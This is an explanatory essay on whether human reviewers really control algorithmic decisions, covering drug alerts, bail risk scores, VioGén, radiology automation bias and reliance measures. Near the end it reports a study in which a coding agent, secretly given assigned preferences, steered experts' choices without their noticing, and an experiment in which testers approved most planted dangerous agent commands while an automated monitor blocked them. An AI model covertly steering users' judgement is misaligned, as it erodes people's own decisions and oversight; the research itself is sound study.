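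Other hospitals have replaced fixed rules with machine learning, which looks for orders that are unusual for the patient. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes such a system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It generated close to 100 times fewer alerts than the old system. The new alerts were five times as likely to be relevant and led to over eight times as many prescribing changes, presumably per alert. If so, total prescribing changes fell to about 8 per cent of their former level, and whether patients are safer depends on how many of the lost changes were worth making.

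In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, another machine-learning system raised alerts on 2.28 per cent of prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55 per cent of the alerts. That rate is unusually high for this field, but doctors could accept an alert just by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier to agree to than giving up a drug they had just chosen.

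### Should a hospital remove a system that doctors mostly override?

Some researchers treat a high override rate as a fault in itself. Van der Sijs cites a proposal that clinicians should override no more than 40 per cent of alerts, but notes that its proposers gave no reason for the figure. Hardly any system in the reviews would meet it. There are stronger reasons to remove alerts that clinicians usually override. Dismissing thousands of useless warnings takes time, and clinicians who get into the habit may dismiss one that would have helped a patient. Baysari and colleagues also provide direct evidence for removal. They compared two hospitals that introduced electronic records with interaction alerts and three that introduced them without, and found that the alerts had no significant effect on clinically relevant interactions or on harm.

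The override rate is the wrong basis for deciding whether to keep alerts, because alerts that are usually overridden can still be worth having. At Baltimore, staff accepted only 5.3 per cent of alerts before the change, but they still erased roughly 3,300 orders in five months. Nobody checked how many of those orders were dangerous, and that number matters more than the 94.7 per cent override rate. An overridden alert may also help if it prompts the doctor to order a blood test. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US government's health research agency, found moderately strong evidence that prescribing systems with such alerts reduce medication errors, despite high override rates. The evidence that they prevent injuries was weaker, except for improved or targeted versions.

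A more modest proposal is to switch off only the alerts that people override most, but doctors and pharmacists disagree about which ones are safe to lose. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) showed 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists the 24 drug interaction alerts that accounted for 72 per cent of interaction alert overrides at a hospital in one month. Most wanted to turn some off, but no alert had the support of more than 13 of the 24 for removal throughout the hospital. Physicians' knowledge of drugs varied, as did routine monitoring across the hospital, so an alert that was redundant on one ward could be useful on another.

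Many respondents wanted to remove an alert because they already knew about the interaction. The alert can still help a clinician who knows about the interaction but has forgotten that this patient takes the other drug. Van der Sijs cites a British study in which 57 per cent of prescribing errors came from carrying out a good plan badly, because the clinician was busy or had been interrupted.

A hospital could settle the question by comparing patients' outcomes with and without a given alert, as the Australian and Dutch studies did for whole sets of alerts. Such comparisons are rare. Of the 44 studies of interaction alerts that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five measured patients' outcomes.

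## When people override an algorithm, are they right?

A pharmacist can grade an overridden drug alert because the patient's chart records what happened next, but a bail court often has no such record. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score that predicts whether the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. If the software recommends release and the judge jails the defendant anyway, nobody learns whether the override was right, because a jailed defendant has no chance to skip court or be arrested again.

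Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also arises outside the courts. An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a child-welfare agency may never learn what happened to a child whose family it did not visit.

### Strict and lenient judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found a way around the problem in a study of 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The software gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining only those with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16 per cent of the total. The judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12 per cent of the people it recommended releasing, counting those who could not pay their bail,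 and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations.

Roughly half of these overrides sent the defendant to jail, so there is no outcome to check. The other half have outcomes, but individual ones are hard to interpret. The study's figures imply that about seven in ten of the defendants released against the software's advice neither missed court nor faced a new arrest. They were still about twice as likely to miss court or be arrested again as the defendants released on its advice. When a defendant released against the advice turns up for trial, the judge may have seen something the software missed, or she may have taken a risk that usually turns out well.

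Assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released also cannot establish how many judges did worse than the software. Angelova and colleagues calculated the share assuming that all of these defendants would have behaved well, and again assuming that none would have. The results ranged from 0 to 98 per cent.

The researchers first had to separate skill from leniency. A judge may override the software because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she is willing to take more or less risk than its designers were. Only the first reason tests her judgement. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the software at her own release rate. If she released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80 per cent who had the lowest risk scores.

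This comparison requires the misconduct rate (the share who miss court or face a new arrest) for all the low-scoring defendants, including those whom judges jailed. That rate can be estimated because judges worked in rotation, so those who covered the same shifts saw similar mixes of defendants but released different shares of them. Suppose one judge releases 80 per cent of the low-scoring defendants and 12 per cent of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90 per cent, and the rate is 13 per cent. If the trend continues, the rate for a judge who released all of them would be about 14 per cent. Angelova and colleagues fitted a line like this to the judges' results at a range of score cut-offs. They rarely had to extend it far, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

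### Most judges did worse than the software

On this measure, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the software. The misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been if the software had chosen the same number of people to release. The researchers estimate that letting the software choose would have prevented about 300 offences a year.

They also found that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or faced a new arrest, but the researchers estimated that only 14.7 per cent would have done so if the judges had released everyone. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the judges tended to jail the safer defendants.

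The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the software. The 69 per cent figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly 100. The gap between 15.9 and 14.7 per cent is barely larger than the standard error of the 14.7 per cent figure. The safer conclusion is that the typical judge was not clearly better than chance at choosing whom to release.

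The 90 per cent figure is more robust. It fell only to 87 per cent when the researchers extended each line no further than the most lenient judge and made cautious assumptions about everyone else, and it was 91 per cent when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), also reports 90 per cent.

The law in this city allowed judges no aim other than low misconduct, though some may still have cared about racial fairness. About a third of the judges produced a smaller gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk than the software would have. However, the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps, so the others do not seem to have traded accuracy for fairness. Luck is not a good explanation either, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the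 second half fairly well.

### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the software. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict performance. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

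The better judges seem to have made better use of information that the software did not have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the software's inputs alone, then compared its accuracy with the judges' own. The better judges were more accurate than the model's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that they had noticed something relevant when they departed from those predictions. Departures by the worse judges mostly added noise, since these judges were less accurate than the model.

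Judges in this court usually decided before the hearing, using a short written report, and the hearing tended to last less than five minutes. The report included details that the software ignored. Worse judges were more likely than better ones to detain people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither is a strong predictor of risk. They were also more likely to release people about whom court staff had recorded a specific warning, even though such warnings are a strong predictor. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

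The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

These contrasts are less precise than they sound. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy for the researchers to reliably identify the top 10 per cent. They put a judge in the better group if her estimated chance of doing worse than the software was below 90 per cent, so some judges in that group probably did worse.

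Judges can also change how often they override without becoming more or less accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly after the vote, and misconduct rates changed little.

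### Kentucky's judges

In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article on the Kentucky Law Journal's website. The Intercept (2020) describes research by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who found that the policy's effect faded as judges went back to their old habits, so overrides became more common. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge overruled the recommended default about two thirds of the time.

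An early study by the economist Alex Albright, described in The Intercept, found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk. The judges may have known things about the defendants that the score left out, so this does not prove that the extra overrides were wrong. But judges who give that reason would need to explain why what they knew counted against Black defendants more often than against white defendants.

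Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), examines why judges follow recommendations. Kentucky's judges could already see each defendant's risk level before 2011, and Albright estimates that they used it in about 80 per cent of cases. Adding an explicit recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common in borderline cases. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Those defendants were obviously low-risk, so judges can hardly have learned anything about them from the recommendation.

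Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed official advice can share the blame with whoever designed it. Release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its software. This fits Albright's explanation, but it is weaker evidence because the agency changed the risk predictions at the same time. If Albright is right, judges may override less often because agreeing with the recommendation better protects them from blame, even if their opinion of the defendants has not changed.

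### Managers who hired against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers judged hires by how long they stayed, because turnover is expensive when workers spend much of their short time with the firm in paid training. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired before.

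Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant and left a better-rated one unhired. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had mostly made exceptions because they spotted strengths that the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed at least as long. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. They considered whether managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for workers who were better in other ways, but found this unlikely to explain the result.

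A high override rate was therefore a warning sign in these firms, but in the bail court it had no clear relation to skill. An organisation can't assume either result applies to its own staff.

Research on doctors who depart from treatment guidelines is just as mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with an irregular heartbeat in which most departures had no measurable medical justification. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

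### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, whose staff Green credits with catching many of the tool's errors, gives more reason for optimism. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener uses a risk score to help decide whether to send a social worker to the family. A software fault miscalculated some families' history with child-welfare services, which made their scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. The accidental fault worked much like a test with deliberately planted errors.

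Screeners followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. They were especially good at noticing families whose displayed score was too low, and were more likely to send a social worker to them. Many of these visits seem to have been worthwhile. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher.

Results for the hotline as a whole also improved. The share of investigated reports that led to a new case or concerned a family that already had one open rose from 37 per cent before the county introduced the tool to 44 per cent afterward. This is weaker evidence, because other things may have changed over the same period. A social worker's decision to open a case is also a human judgement and doesn't prove that a child was in danger. There is no such decision to examine for families that the screeners turned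 away.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) links the screeners' success to the information they had. The fault corrupted the inputs to the score, but screeners could still look up the family's correct history in the county's records. The bail judges usually had only a short report and a few minutes. Access to information cannot be the whole explanation, because the better and worse judges read the same kind of report.

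The screeners' success also concerns only scores that the software had failed to calculate as intended. A correctly calculated score can still be badly wrong about a particular child, and the study did not measure whether screeners noticed that. Officials also do not always resist faulty calculations. Albright describes research on American sentencing guidelines in which miscalculated recommendations changed the sentences that judges imposed.

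### Authority without accuracy

The bail judges clearly had the power to decide. They released more than half of the people the software recommended detaining and jailed thousands of others it recommended releasing. A defendant can reasonably hold the judge responsible for his detention, however poor her reasons were. Even an inaccurate override is evidence that the software did not determine the outcome.

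The judge's override rate isn't evidence that she would catch the software's mistakes. If her overrides are no better than chance, she is no more useful for catching them than the person in the benefits office who clicks at random. She may still satisfy a city that wants a named official to answer for each detention, but the city couldn't rely on her to correct errors.

A record of accurate overrides is stronger evidence of control than the number of overrides, however high. Someone who is right more often than chance must have had relevant information, understood it and been willing to act on it, which are three of the conditions for real decision-making. The screeners' different treatment of right and wrong scores is therefore better evidence that they exercised judgement than the judges' 18 per cent override rate.

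Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule about human oversight suits everyone, because the most skilled judges improve on the software and most of the others would do better to follow it. They suggest teaching judges which extra facts matter, telling them how the people they released behaved, and giving the software the facts that skilled judges use.

Few organisations could repeat the study. It depended on cases reaching judges almost at random and on a single aim set by law. At sentencing, by contrast, judges may pursue several aims, so a decision that looks wrong as a prediction of reoffending may be right for another reason. The study also needed a lot of data, and even an average of about 600 cases per judge was too few to assess most judges individually. An organisation with similar records might learn whether its reviewers as a group improve on the software, but often not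 which reviewers to trust.

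## What does it show when people accept or barely edit what the machine proposes?

The bail judges overrode their software in 18 per cent of cases, which gave researchers thousands of overrides to examine. Many reviewers override far less often. The benefits officer agrees with 97 per cent of the recommendations she receives, so an office that wants to know whether she thinks for herself has to rely mostly on cases where she agreed.

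The meaning of a reviewer's agreement with the software depends on when she saw its recommendation. If she decided the claim before seeing it (blind agreement), she reached her answer without the software's help. If she saw the recommendation first (exposed agreement), she may have worked out the answer herself, been swayed by the recommendation, or copied it. Most workplace records contain only exposed agreement, because the software displays its recommendation when the reviewer opens the file.

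An organisation can measure blind agreement, which is how often people reach the machine's answer before seeing it, on a sample of cases. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists read mammograms without any AI output, then reassessed them with it. A benefits office could hide the recommendation on one claim in fifty until the officer has entered a provisional decision. She may take more care over those claims, so the sample shows what she can do unaided but not necessarily how she handles the other 49. Blind agreement also does not prove that the answer is right, since the officer and the software may lack the same document.

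### Agreement by chance

When nearly all cases have the same answer, agreement with the software can be close to worthless as evidence of human judgement, even if people decide without seeing its recommendation. Suppose the software recommends granting 95 per cent of claims. An officer who grants every claim without reading it will agree with the software 95 per cent of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if the two sets of decisions were unrelated:

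κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows three officers who each decide 1,000 claims blind and agree with the software on 950 of them.

| Officer | Both grant | Both refuse | Only software refuses | Only officer refuses | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
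| Grants everything | 950 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| Reads each claim | 925 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 0.47 |
| Reads each claim, harder caseload | 475 | 475 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 0.90 |

The second officer and the software each grant 95 per cent of claims. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both grant 90.25 per cent and both refuse 0.25 per cent, so they would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance. They actually agree on 95 per cent, which gives her a kappa of 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47. The agreement rate does not show that they refused 50 claims each but had only 25 of those refusals in common.

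Like Douer and Meyer's responsibility score, kappa depends on the mix of cases, as the third row shows. It also can't distinguish independent judgement from copying, because an officer who sees and repeats every recommendation has a kappa of 1.

### Police and VioGén

Spain's VioGén system shows how little a high agreement rate tells us when people have already seen the machine's proposal. When a woman reports violence by a partner, a police officer fills in a form with 35 risk indicators, such as whether the attacker used a weapon or showed controlling behaviour. The software assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, the level determines which protection measures the police choose. At the lowest levels they make occasional, discreet checks on the woman, and at the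 highest they may guard her home or track the aggressor's movements. They reassess the risk periodically.

Police officers can change the risk level that Viogén assigns, but they keep it in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from this that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". The figure may be old, since BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* attributes it to a 2014 study.

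The conclusion is plausible, but the figure alone does not prove it. Officers saw the computed level before they accepted it, so nobody knows how often they would have chosen the same level without seeing it. The cases where a mistake would matter most also count for little in the overall rate. The chief inspector the BBC interviewed leads officers who receive about ten reports a day, and the system classes nine or ten women a month as at extreme risk. If both figures describe the same area, extreme cases make up only about 3 per cent of reports. Officers there could change the level in every extreme case and still agree with the software 97 per cent of the time.

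Officers also influence the result before the software calculates it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising the Eticas audit, notes that officers have to turn a victim's account into yes-or-no answers, often while she is in shock. More than 80 per cent of the women the auditors interviewed described problems with the questionnaire. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger could answer a doubtful question differently and get a higher risk level without overriding anything. If the officer misunderstands her, the risk level will be misleading, and accepting it passes on the officer's own mistake.

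Judging the 95 per cent figure requires knowing what happened to the women afterward. Eticas, a foundation that examines algorithms, had offered the interior ministry a free and confidential audit since 2018, but the ministry did not take it up. The foundation instead reverse-engineered the system from outside and published *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government had still not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that Spain overhauled the system after further criticism.

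Outcome data would leave some questions open. The case in the BBC's headline shows that a "medium" rating can be fatally wrong, but it doesn't show how often officers had enough information to notice. When a woman with a high rating comes to no further harm, we can't tell from the outcome alone whether the rating exaggerated the danger or the protection worked.

### What people do with a wrong suggestion

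Experimenters avoid this difficulty by choosing cases with known answers and making some of the machine's suggestions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. The researchers had written the suggestions, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

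*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* comes closer to counting changed answers. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, where there was none, so the correct response was to rate them unremarkable.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly: wrong suggestion | Scans rated unremarkable: no AI | Scans rated unremarkable: false AI finding |
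|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The radiologists' experience made little difference when the tool's suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. A hospital that measured only how often its radiologists agreed with an accurate tool would therefore see almost no difference between its newest and most senior staff.

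The two studies differ on how well the most experienced readers resist wrong suggestions. In the mammogram study, these readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, while in the aneurysm study the false findings did not change their rate. The aneurysm result rests on only 30 readings for each level of experience. The mammogram figures also overstate how many correct ratings people gave up, because they compare ratings made after wrong suggestions with ratings made after right ones, and the right suggestions probably helped.

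Some of the difference between juniors and seniors comes from skill unrelated to AI, since people who can't answer unaided have no answer of their own to defend. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' diagnostic accuracy on malignant breast cases, while advanced trainees' accuracy held steady. But the early-stage trainees put only 44 per cent of malignant cases in the right category even when the AI was correct.

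Skill doesn't always protect people from a machine's influence either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection.

### Switching to good advice and resisting bad advice

An experiment reveals more if it records each person's answer before and after the advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, notes that someone who follows correct advice may have recognised that it was correct or may already have had the same answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore measures reliance only when the person's first answer differed from the machine's. One of its measures is the switch fraction, the share of these cases in which the person changed to the machine's answer.

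The switch fraction does not distinguish good switches from bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures that do, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definitions:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which she changed to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer.

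Suppose two officers each decide the same 200 claims, first alone and then with the software's recommendation. Each officer gets 160 right alone, and the software gets 180 right. Neither officer changes an answer that matches the software's.

| First answers | Claims | Officer A finally right | Officer B finally right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer and software both right | 144 | 144 | 144 |
| Only the software right | 36 | 27 | 27 |
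| Only the officer right | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 175 | 183 |

Both officers have a RAIR of 27/36, or 75 per cent, but officer A's RSR is 4/16, or 25 per cent, and officer B's is 12/16, or 75 per cent. When officer A disagreed with the software, she switched to its answer three times out of four whether it was right or wrong, so she could not tell its good advice from its bad. She still got more right than the 160 she had managed alone, because the software was better than she was, but she would have done better by copying it every time. Officer B got more right than the software did, and more than she had on her own.

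Their agreement rates barely show this. Officer A's final decisions matched the software's in 187 cases (93.5 per cent) and officer B's in 179 (89.5 per cent). A manager who saw only those figures could reasonably attribute the gap to temperament.

RSR resembles the catch rate, but it covers only cases where the recommendation was wrong and the person's first answer was right. It leaves out the errors she could not have caught because she made them too, so she can have a high RSR and still have a low catch rate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures like these, also finds little research on how valid they are across fields.

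*Explain To Decide* reports that Schemmer and colleagues found that explaining the AI's advice affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR. A later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), fits this pattern. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both results support Green's doubts about explanations as a remedy.

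Asking people for a first answer can change what they do next. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people who had already answered rejected most of the advice that contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong. The radiologists in the mammogram study saw the suggestion while forming their opinion, and the less experienced ones mostly went along with it. The tasks were too different for a firm comparison, but people may defend an answer more once they have given it.

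### Edits

When the machine writes a draft instead of recommending a yes or no, people can accept part of it. Organisations tend to count the drafts people change or measure the edit distance, which is usually the fewest characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text.

Neither measure accounts for meaning. If a doctor changes "You can stop the tablets" to "You can't stop the tablets", the edit distance is only 2, but the edit might prevent serious harm. Changing "Dear" to "Hi" in the greeting gives an edit distance of 4 and shows only that she read the first word.

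*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly always had to edit them when they did. The edits may reflect active control, but they may also reflect length, since the drafts tended to be longer than what clinicians write themselves. A clinician who trims a wordy draft to her usual length can produce a large edit distance without checking any medical claims.

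Researchers can tell whether editing catches mistakes only if they know where the mistakes are. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, and physicians sent some of the messages without correcting them. If a physician had only polished the greeting in such a message, that would have counted as an edit, but the patient would still have received the wrong advice.

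People can also reuse most of a draft while disagreeing with it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied security analysts on a university network who used an AI system's draft reports on possible attacks. Across 108 tickets, the analysts kept some of the system's text in 91 per cent of final reports, but its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommended action in 69 per cent. Analysts who removed the recommendation still reused a median of 94.2 per cent of the draft, compared with 97.2 per cent for those who kept it. Text reuse alone would not have shown that the first group had rejected the draft's main conclusion.

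The analysts removed recommendations selectively. They struck out 24 of the 40 attached to findings the system had marked as uncertain, 10 of the 30 attached to findings it had marked as malicious, and none of the other 38. They also had local knowledge. According to the paper, students on this network run their own devices, so it is ordinary for a student to set up an encrypted tunnel. The study did not establish that every removal was right, but it recorded the verdict, the action and the wording separately, which any organisation that reviews AI drafts could do.

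### Experts with an opinionated agent

Measures such as RSR require a right answer, and much expert work has none. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin measured deference without needing one in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 study from the AI company Anthropic. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The practitioners had to decide, for example, whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and finally whether to expand the programme or end it (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

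Both options in each choice were defensible. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour for each participant and each choice, and the participants did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

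On the four analytical choices, the experts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. A coin flip had set the agent's preference, so they would have matched it about half the time if they had ignored it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's preference raised the chance of choosing an option by 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, about 72 per cent of these decisions would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently, and by that standard the experts themselves settled only about 28 per cent.

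The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant. But participants based that recommendation on an analysis shaped by the four earlier choices. In an exploratory calculation, the agent's assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

Both options were reasonable in every case, so no single decision to follow the agent was a mistake, and KIberblick notes that a reviewer who looks only for errors would find nothing. But the participants lost the chance to apply their own judgement to questions that only judgement could settle. In 39 per cent of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent stated its view first in 77 per cent, often probably before the participants had formed their own. When participants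 had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60 per cent of the time, so having an opinion gave them some protection against the agent's influence.

Participants' accounts did not reveal the agent's influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views.

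Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Other research supports him. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed it more often, but their answers accounted for only 18 per cent of that variation. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which listing prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents denied it.

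The 86 per cent figure may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers had told the agent to take sides, which probably made it more persuasive than usual. The study used only one task and synthetic data, and participants knew the methods but not the field. Nearly a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had started.

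Agents favour some options even without such instructions. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. A coin flip pushed different analysts in different directions, but in ordinary use the same agent would tend to push them all the same way. Two analysts who both used it could therefore agree without either having confirmed the other's judgement.

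## What happens when users approve an AI agent's actions one by one?

Claude Code, the agent that swayed the analysts' choices of method, can also act on a user's computer. If a programmer tells it to fix a failing test, it runs the tests, reads the error message, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, where each step depends on what the agent learned from the previous one. The programmer therefore can't know at the start exactly which commands it will try to run.

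In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A prompt shows the user the proposed action, and she can approve or reject it. For some commands she can also click "don't ask again". Her answer matters more when the action is hard to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so she can reverse a bad edit, but those copies don't help if a command deletes a remote database.

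### Why users reject plans but not commands

Users approve 97 per cent of an agent's requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for a whole task. Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many users click by reflex.

Part of the gap arises because users who reject a plan are often asking for a new draft. The dialogue described in Anthropic's *Permission modes* offers "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell the agent what to change. If users eventually accepted every plan, a 39 per cent rejection rate would mean about 64 requests for changes for every 100 plans accepted.

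Plans are also easier to judge, because a programmer knows what she wants built and a plan describes it in ordinary language. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that an approval prompt shows a command but not its effects. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. Plans are also rarer, so reviewing them takes less patience. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of logs from real users, the step that ends planning made up 0.1 per cent of the agents' actions but 14.7 per cent of the last actions in a turn. The paper concludes that users often interrupt at that point.

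The commands may also deserve approval more often than the plans do. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, evaluates requests to act outside a restricted area of the computer and approves around 99 per cent of them. A reviewer can therefore evaluate every request and still approve a larger share than Claude Code's users do, so the 97 per cent figure does not prove that those users are inattentive. The 39 per cent figure shows that users will reject a proposal that they understand and dislike, but not whether they would notice a dangerous command.

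### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested this with planted errors. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

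Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often their decisions differed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped, only one stopped, and neither stopped.

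| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check after auto mode. If a command had run only when both the tester and auto mode allowed it, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. This assumes the testers would have behaved the same way in that role, but someone who saw only the few commands that got past an automated check might read them more carefully.

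Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles alert fatigue among doctors, but is easier to interpret because refusing was always the right response. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

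### How far the result carries over

The testers could not damage anything of their own, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, who may lose her company's data by approving the wrong command. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether about one tester in seven was reliably careful or everyone was careful about one time in seven.

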